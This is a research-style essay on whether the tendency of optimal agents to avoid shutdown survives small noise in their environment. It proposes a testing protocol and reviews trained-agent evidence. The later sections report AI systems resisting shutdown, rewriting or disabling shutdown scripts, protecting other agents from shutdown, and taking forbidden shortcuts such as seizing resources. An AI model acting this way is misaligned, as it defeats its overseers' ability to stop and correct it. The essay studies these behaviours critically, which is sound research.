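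In the fork, too, if the random rows include every state, a shut-down agent eventually leaves shutdown, and under average reward the two actions tie at any ε above zero. Christ and Yannakakis's preferred method would change nothing here, because each row of the fork has a single nonzero entry, which has to stay at 1. A better test is to list the states that a mistake could plausibly lead to for each action, and spread that action's random row over only those states. If the only state listed for shutdown is shutdown itself, the noise can't switch the agent back on.

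Even then, it matters whether the agent can correct its mistakes. The next table shows five versions of the fork with three outcomes, uniform rewards and ε = 0.01. It replaces each random row with its average, in which all the permitted states are equally likely. The permitted states are the three outcomes in the middle three versions and all six states in the last version.

| Where the noise acts | Probability of staying on, average reward | Probability of staying on, γ = 0.99 | Average one-off cost worth paying, γ = 0.99 |
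|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.7500 | 0.7475 | 24.5 |
| Once, at the junction | 0.7475 | 0.7450 | 24.3 |
| At every step from the junction on, and the agent can aim again each time | 0.7475 | 0.7450 | 24.3 |
| At every step from the junction on, and the agent has no further choices | 0.5000 | 0.6231 | 12.2 |
| At every step, shutdown included | Tie for every goal | 0.7450 | 12.1 |

In the fourth version, the agent drifts among the three outcomes whatever it chose at the junction, so its choice makes no difference in the long run. If a programmer added noise to every row of the original fork, the tendency to stay on would collapse under average reward. This would happen because the outcomes offer no actions, not because the noise is irregular. The grid and the Pac-Man ring avoid this problem because the agent can keep steering.

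These values are exact, so the program should reproduce them before it uses any random rows. The last version is a special case of a check that works in every environment. If we mix the same fixed row into every transition, the noise doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the optimal policies are exactly those of the noise-free environment at the lower discount rate γ(1 − ε).

Another check is the opposite extreme, ε = 1. With separate random rows over all states, nothing distinguishes the action that used to lead to shutdown from the other action, so each should be optimal for half of goals on average. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves a related result for whole policies. If the transition probabilities are uniformly random, a uniform prior over reward functions gives every deterministic policy the same weight on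 average.

Large environments need a smaller Dirichlet parameter. With all parameters equal to 1, a random row over 57 states spreads its probability so widely that every row has nearly the same effect, which makes the test too easy. The expected value of a row typically varies by only 13 per cent as much as the values of the states themselves. With parameters of 0.01, most of each row's probability falls on one or two states, and the figure rises to 80 per cent. Both settings are worth running.

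### Random noise and worst-case noise

Random draws show what usually happens, but they can miss the worst case. Suppose the noise acts once, at the junction, with ε = 0.1. Random rows lower the probability of staying on under average reward from 0.75 to about 0.725. An adversary who must choose the noise before the goal is drawn can lower it to 0.7125 by sending every slip to an outcome the agent wasn't aiming for. An adversary who sees each goal first can lower it to 0.70 by sending every slip to the worst outcome for that goal.

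The last figure is the share of goals that favour staying on under every permitted version of the noise, so it is the right one to report if we want a guarantee. It doesn't describe any single environment, because the noise changes with the goal.

Adversarial search matters even more for orbits. At ε = 0.01, slips between outcomes reverse the orbits of only about one uniform goal in 40,000, so a program would have to sample about 120,000 orbits to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a reversed one. It's much faster to test likely candidates directly, such as the goal that gives a reward of 1 to every state except one.

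### Drawing goals and solving them

For each pair of values of ε and γ, the program should do the following:

1. Create 100 perturbed copies of the environment.
2. Draw 1,000 reward functions for each copy, and reuse the same ones at every ε and γ.
3. Find the optimal policy for each reward function, and subtract the value of shutting down from the value of staying on.
4. Record whether the difference is positive, negative or too small to call, and keep its size as the strength of the incentive.
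5. For some of the goals, shuffle the rewards among the states a few hundred times, leave the dynamics alone, and count how many arrangements favour each action.

Policy iteration is a good solver for environments of this size. It computes the value of the current policy exactly, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until nothing improves. Christ and Yannakakis construct an MDP with N states and prove that the standard version needs a number of rounds that grows faster than any fixed power of N, even after any perturbation of up to 1/N. This result is for total reward, and a similar one holds for average reward. At a fixed discount rate below 1, the number of rounds has a polynomial upper bound. The method is usually fast in practice, but an average-reward run should still have a cap on the number of rounds.

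Value iteration updates the values repeatedly until they hardly change, so its answers are approximate. If the last update changed no value by more than 0.000001, the values can still be wrong by about 0.001 at γ = 0.999. The program should then count a goal as undecided if the values of the two actions differ by less than 0.002. In the fork with uniform rewards, this leaves only about four goals in a million undecided.

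Ties are a bigger problem when rewards can only be 0 or 1. In the noise-free fork with three outcomes, half of such goals are ties. Many programs break ties by taking the first action on the list, so they would report that 94 per cent of goals favour staying on if that action is listed first, and 44 per cent if it is listed second. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which also samples reward functions uniformly, warns of the same sensitivity. In one of its examples, a tiny change to the rewards along one path rules out half of the optimal policies.

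In the fork, the noise-free share is 3/4 for any continuous reward distribution, but the distribution affects how quickly noise lowers that share. For small ε, random rows at the junction lower it by about 0.25ε with uniform rewards. If the chance of a reward below x is x⁹, so that most states are nearly ideal, the share falls by about 0.45ε. With the mirror-image distribution, where most states are nearly worthless, it falls by only 0.12ε. Goals drawn from any of the three distributions count as "randomly generated" in the sense of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, so not knowing the agent's goals is no reason to test only the uniform one.

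Orbits soon become too large to list. The fork's six states allow 720 arrangements of a goal, but the grid's 11 states allow almost 40 million. If 60 per cent of the arrangements in an orbit favour staying on, a sample of 100 shuffles will fail to show a majority about 3 per cent of the time. If the true share is 52 per cent, a similar error rate requires about 2,400 shuffles, so it's better to report orbits this close to an even split as undecided.

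The experiment has to vary ε and γ jointly, because the effect of noise that acts at every step depends on how ε compares with 1 − γ. A reasonable grid would use values of ε from 0.000001 to 1, each about three times the last, and several values of γ from 0.9 to 0.9999. The average-reward case needs a separate run, because setting γ very close to 1 is not a substitute.

### How many samples are enough

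Suppose noise lowers the share of goals that favour staying on from 0.75 to 0.74. The table shows how many goals we need to test for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this change at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Method | Goals needed |
|---|---|
| Count goals with noise and compare the share with the known value, 0.75 | About 15,000 |
| Count separate samples with and without noise | About 30,000 in each |
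| Count the same goals with and without noise | About 800 |
| Average the best reward from staying on, and compare it with 0.75 | About 3,000 |

Reusing the same goals helps so much because most of them give the same result both times, and only the goals whose result changes are informative. The figure of 800 assumes that all the changes are in one direction, as they are for slips between outcomes under average reward. The last method requires uniform rewards and permanent shutdown because it relies on the equality behind the lower bound on survival. It discards less information than a yes-or-no count.

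Sampling more goals doesn't make up for sampling too few perturbed environments. With ε = 0.1 at the fork's junction, the true share varies between random environments with a standard deviation of about 0.005. A program that sampled a million goals in one such environment might give a precise estimate of 0.72 or 0.73, but neither would be the average for this kind of noise. Using 100 environments reduces the standard error of the average to about 0.0005. The spread between environments is also worth reporting, because someone with a particular machine has only one environment.

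### Which results would count

At any fixed discount rate below 1, and with continuous rewards, the general bound on noise guarantees that the share returns to its noise-free value as ε goes to zero, so a run that appears to contradict this would indicate a bug. We don't know how small ε has to be in larger environments for the share to come close to that value.

One way to measure this is to find the threshold ε at which the share in the three-outcome fork falls from about 0.75 to 0.70. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.19 when the noise acts only at the junction, and about 0.0024 when it acts at every step and the agent has no further choices. In the second case, the threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − γ, so it is even smaller for a more patient agent.

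The incentive would be robust in practice if the threshold in the grid and the Pac-Man game stayed near the error rates of real machines, such as one in a hundred, as the environments grew and the agent became more patient. If the threshold shrank in proportion to 1 − γ there too, or fell quickly as the number of states grew, the incentive would survive only noise too small to matter. A share that fell below one half at a small ε in these environments would be stronger evidence against robustness. With uniform rewards and permanent shutdown, though, that result would contradict the floor under survival, so the code would need checking first.

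For orbits, the relevant figure is the share in which staying on lacks a majority, and the question is whether that share goes to zero as ε does. A single reversed orbit doesn't answer this. A smaller one-off cost also doesn't show that the tendency has gone, as the last row of the first table illustrates.

### What researchers have computed so far

Turner and colleagues released code that computes POWER and optimality probability for uniform rewards, but only in small deterministic environments. Their published values are still useful for checking a new program. For example, a state where the agent can stay, or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, has a POWER of 2/3. If the neighbouring state always sends the agent straight back, the POWER is

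(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

which is about 0.588 at γ = 0.9.

The largest published measurements are of POWER in mazes. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) placed two agents, representing a human and a powerful AI, in a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 961 joint positions. They drew the two agents' reward functions independently. They trained the human agent on each of its reward functions, froze the resulting policies, and trained the AI agent against them. They then calculated each agent's POWER in every joint position.

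Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, although their goals were unrelated. The correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.54 for short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and about −0.32 for far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99). When a new rule stopped the agents from occupying the same cell, the correlation became about −0.45 at both discount rates. The negative correlation weakened for the short-sighted agents because both lost POWER by standing next to each other. It strengthened for the far-sighted agents because the AI agent could now trap the human agent in a dead end.

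Changing the dynamics also reversed the ranking of individual positions. At γ = 0.1, the human agent's POWER was 0.680 with the AI agent beside it in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI agent at a junction. Under the new rule, these values became 0.640 and 0.651. A program should therefore record rankings as well as averages. The new rule changed which moves were possible rather than slightly changing their probabilities, so this result doesn't show that POWER is fragile under noise.

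Harris and simonsdsuo also noticed that the advantage of trapping the human agent appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. Testing only two discount rates would show that the advantage had changed between them, but not where or how suddenly, so it makes sense to use several values of γ in a noisy test too.

No published experiment seems to have directly tested how irregular noise changes the share of goals that favour staying on. The earlier experiments measured POWER rather than optimality probability, and their write-up describes no random transitions. The group that ran them has since released its code, which could be a starting point for the protocol here. Newer experiments on trained systems, such as *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), score language models' answers instead of solving for optimal policies.

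## What trained agents show

The calculations so far concern optimal policies, but nobody can compute an optimal policy for a chatbot or a walking robot. Developers instead train such systems, adjusting them step by step in response to rewards or examples. Training may stop well short of the optimum, and an agent learns nothing about rewards it never encounters. Turner and Tadepalli add that a trained agent may not pursue reward at all. Reward changes the agent's behavior during training but doesn't have to become its goal. So even if noise left every optimal policy unchanged, one trained agent might accept shutdown and another might avoid it for reasons unrelated to optimality. As before, figures without a named source are calculations, not published findings.

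### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. It applies to any procedure that turns a target into a choice, where the target might be a reward function and the procedure might be a whole training run. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure ends in the set of outcomes A when its target is θ, and define f(B | θ) in the same way. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that, for every target θ,

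if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φθ) > f(A | φθ).

Whenever the procedure favours A, the same rearrangement of its target makes it favour B. So in every orbit, at least as many targets lead it to favour B as A. If n different permutations work this way, and they never turn two targets into the same one, then at least n times as many targets lead it to favour B as A.

In one example, a Pac-Man player reads a number from 1 to 6, dies if it is 1, and otherwise survives. The player isn't maximising anything, but changing a 1 to a 2 makes it survive instead of die, so it is retargetable from death to survival. A player that dies on every number is not retargetable in this way.

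The definition requires exact permutations only of the target. The outcomes don't have to be exact copies of one another, as long as the choice changes when it should. However, Turner and Tadepalli's proofs for standard decision rules do require exact copies, so with irregular noise we have to check directly whether the choice changes.

The shutdown fork passes this check when slips lead only to shutdown, but fails it at any slip probability ε above zero when slips lead from one outcome to another. Even then, if the rewards of all lasting states are more than ε apart, slips never change the choice, and the full k-to-1 tendency remains. With three outcomes and uniform rewards, 89 per cent of goals meet this requirement at ε = 0.01 and 24 per cent at ε = 0.1. Most orbits keep their full majority even at ε = 0.1, so the requirement is stricter than necessary.

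Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that, "under rather mild conditions", a procedure that gradually approaches one with the tendency will have the tendency after a finite time. Those conditions would have to rule out ties. For example, suppose an agent's probability of staying on rises smoothly with the advantage of doing so, and its goals come from the orbit that reversed under small slips. As ε shrinks, the agent's probabilities approach their noise-free values, but the orbit stays reversed for every ε above zero.

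A training procedure can be retargetable even if it often fails. Suppose there are two outcomes besides shutdown, and a training run finds the best of the three for a given goal with probability 1 − q but otherwise produces an agent that shuts down. The procedure is retargetable as long as q is below one half. At q = 0.4, staying on is the more likely result for two thirds of goals, the same share as for optimal agents. But only 40 per cent of the trained agents stay on, because training fails for 40 per cent of those whose goals favour it. Staying on can therefore be the more likely result for most goals even if most trained agents shut down.

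Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, an early method for learning video games, which can't find its way out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, however the rewards are rearranged. A learner that can explore the next three rooms may stay for the key if the key is worth more than a sword found outside, and leave if we swap the two rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable and so produce more agents that seek power. If so, we can't infer much about how stronger agents will behave from weak ones that accept shutdown.

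### Survival under the wrong rewards

Some trained agents stay "alive" even when their rewards give them no reason to. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues studied agents that learn from a fixed record of earlier behaviour and can't try out actions themselves. One task was to control the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. A fall ends the episode early.

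The researchers replaced the rewards in the record with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the negatives of the true rewards. The true rewards included a bonus for every step the robot stayed up, so negating them turned that bonus into a penalty. The next table gives the average number of steps per episode for three learning methods (ATAC, IQL and CQL) trained on a record of mediocre hopping. The episodes in the record averaged 457 steps, and the maximum was 1,000.

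| Rewards used in training | ATAC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 808 | 571 | 851 |
| All zero | 1,000 | 539 | 595 |
| Random | 999 | 595 | 447 |
| Negated | 998 | 631 | 962 |

ATAC agents stayed up longer with any of the wrong rewards than with the true ones. Part of the gap could arise because Li and colleagues deleted the moments of falling from the records with wrong rewards. When they also deleted the falls from the record with true rewards, ATAC agents lasted 840 steps, so the deletion explains little of the gap here. It explains much more of the gap in a record of random movements, where ATAC agents lasted 79 steps with the true rewards, 567 with the true rewards and the falls deleted, and 959 with negated rewards.

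Li and colleagues attribute the result to pessimism in the learning method and to the training data. An offline learner can't find out what happens in situations missing from its training data, so many methods treat the outcomes there as bad. The agent then does best by staying in familiar situations for as long as possible, which Li and colleagues call its "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately maximises the reward it receives while staying within the training data. In the hopper's data, the long episodes are the ones in which it didn't fall, so an agent that stays within that data also stays upright.

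If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear with different data, and in most cases it did. Every episode of another simulated robot, the half-cheetah, lasts 1,000 steps, so agents can't gain by making an episode last longer. Half-cheetah agents trained with wrong rewards usually did no better than agents that only imitated the record. When the hopper's record contained more varied behaviour, agents trained with wrong rewards also generally did worse than those trained with true ones, because there were many ways to stay within the record.

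Counting goals can't explain why the hopper stays upright. If all the rewards are zero, permuting them changes nothing, and an optimal agent is indifferent between standing and falling. An agent that survives under every target also trivially satisfies the definition of retargetability, because no target favours death. Survival under many different rewards is therefore weak evidence that an agent is pursuing any of them.

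The same mechanism could lead an agent to avoid shutdown. If the training data never include an orderly shutdown, a pessimistic learner might avoid one only because it is unfamiliar. Adding examples of harmless shutdowns could remove the aversion without changing any rewards. Li and colleagues warn that new reward labels can't easily correct a bias in the data. Their experiments changed the rewards but not the dynamics, and no later study seems to have tested whether the hopper's survival instinct persists under irregular noise. Much of the newer evidence about survival comes from language models.

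### Shortcuts by language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model with tools for acting on a computer. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko tested how often such agents break a rule when doing so would help them finish a job. Each of their seven tasks has an official procedure and a forbidden shortcut. In one task, a team is running out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent can take some from another team. In another, the operators are about to retire the machine the agent needs for its analysis, and the agent can interfere with the shutdown controls. Some of the other tasks involve rule-breaking that isn't a standard example of self-preservation or resource gathering.

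Ten models each attempted eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent). The table below shows how the rate changed between versions.

| Change to the task | Change in the shortcut rate |
|---|---|
| The official procedure no longer works | +15.7 points |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| The rules about the shortcut are vague | +4.8 points |
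| The permitted shortcut no longer helps | −7.6 points |

The first three rows compare each version with the basic one, and the last compares two versions that both permit the shortcut. Each version had 210 runs, so these differences and the total imply a rate between 1 and 3 per cent in the basic version. Telling the agent that the task was critical had no comparable effect.

The differences between models were just as large. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. With 168 runs per model, a model with a true rate of nearly 2 per cent could still show zero. In a smaller follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs in which the official procedure was blocked. A reminder to report problems instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4 of 18.

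The last row of the table is the best evidence that usefulness matters, because the rules permitted the shortcut in both versions. But it doesn't show how the agents made their choices. They might have compared the consequences of their options, or they might have learned in training to use whatever tool completes a task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that their results don't by themselves confirm instrumental convergence, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. The zeros are just as hard to interpret, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 may have learned to respect rules of this kind. If so, their results would be little evidence of what they would do without that training.

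These results don't test small noise either. Rewording a rule doesn't change what any command does to the computer, so the transition probabilities stay the same. It changes what the agent reads and may change what the agent is trying to do. (The stability bound for fixed policies can cover a reworded prompt, but only because it counts the text as part of the state.) Blocking the official procedure does change the dynamics, but the change is large, because a procedure that almost always worked now never works.

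### Shutdown tests

The best-known shutdown test, by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, gives a model a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, the model is told that asking for the next problem will shut down the computer. It can allow the shutdown, or interfere with the shutdown script and carry on. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that rates of interference reached 97 per cent even when models were explicitly told not to interfere.

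Researchers disagree about what such rates mean. A follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, cited by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, attributes much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions, since the model has an unfinished task and hasn't been told whether the task or the shutdown takes priority. Ambiguity may not explain all of the behaviour. In an article summarised in Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, the psychologist Peter Marshall notes that resistance disappeared in one experiment when researchers gave shutdown priority, but some remained in a much larger experiment.

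In October 2026, the Chinese safety organisation Fangcun AI gave a similar series of problems to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The model disabled the shutdown script in 39 per cent of trials when the testers only warned it of the coming shutdown, and in 2.56 per cent when they told it to allow the shutdown. The script and the model's ability to change it were the same in both conditions, so the fifteenfold difference came from the instruction and not from the environment's dynamics.

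Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports a similar rate for a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that DeepSeek had paid for an assessment, found that the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40 per cent of the relevant tests when the testers added no guardrails. A different instruction could have changed either this figure or the 39 per cent in the other test, so their similarity doesn't show that 40 per cent is typical of these models.

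The sensitivity to instructions doesn't show retargetability, because "allow the shutdown" isn't a permutation of "solve these problems". To test the definition, researchers would need targets that assign the same rewards to the outcomes in a different order. For example, they could promise a model ten points for one outcome and five for another, then swap the two, and do this for every arrangement.

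Training can make models resist shutdown more or less often. Fangcun AI judged the new DeepSeek model better than its predecessors at obeying explicit instructions to allow shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites 2023 research in which language models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. It adds that choosing to keep running in a test doesn't show that a model has a goal of self-preservation.

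Agents have also tried to protect other agents, which self-preservation can't directly explain. *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, a Bulgarian news report, describes a test in which researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford told agents to shut down another system. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases, and one called it attempted murder. They resisted more often when the shutdown seemed more final. In the restart version of the fork, an agent likewise has more to lose from a shutdown that is likely to last. But the agents in this test weren't facing their own shutdown, and they may have been repeating attitudes towards killing that are common in human writing.

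*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of published experiments, calls the evidence from two other studies of self-preservation consistent but weak. Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in crises where a model could preserve its goal only by taking a harmful action. A model that took that action might simply have been solving the immediate problem. Greenblatt and colleagues found that models behaved strategically to avoid having their values changed, but did so much less often when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat. The review concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger.

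One design avoids some of these problems by changing the model's role instead of the facts. *Existential Indifference* describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model has to decide on a software upgrade, either as the system already in use or as its possible replacement. If the model exaggerates the costs of switching only when it would be replaced, a general dislike of upgrades can't be the reason. Training could still have produced this bias without any calculation about future rewards.

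### How noise could reach a trained agent

An optimal policy takes every transition probability into account, so a tiny change can reverse a choice between two actions of nearly equal value. A trained agent with a fixed policy can respond only to what it observes. Suppose a run includes 20 tool calls, each with at most a 0.001 chance of failing. In at least 98 per cent of runs, no call fails and the agent sees what it would have seen without noise. Unless developers retrain the agent or tell it about the failures, the share of runs that show any given behaviour can change by at most two percentage points.

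This limit doesn't depend on the agent's goals, on symmetry or on how irregular the failures are. But it doesn't apply to an agent that developers train in the noisy environment, and it becomes weaker in longer runs. If each call had a 0.01 probability of failing, about 18 per cent of runs with 20 calls would have at least one failure. That is enough to allow a large relative change in a behaviour that normally occurs in 2 per cent of runs.

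A direct test would keep all the instructions in *Instrumental Choices* the same and make the official procedure fail occasionally, with different odds in each task. Detecting an increase in the shortcut rate from 2 to 4 per cent would take about 1,100 runs with the failures and 1,100 without. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that repeating their 1,680 runs would cost about $300, so this test would cost roughly $400. Researchers would also have to train matching agents with and without noise to find out whether it changes what agents learn, which would cost far more.
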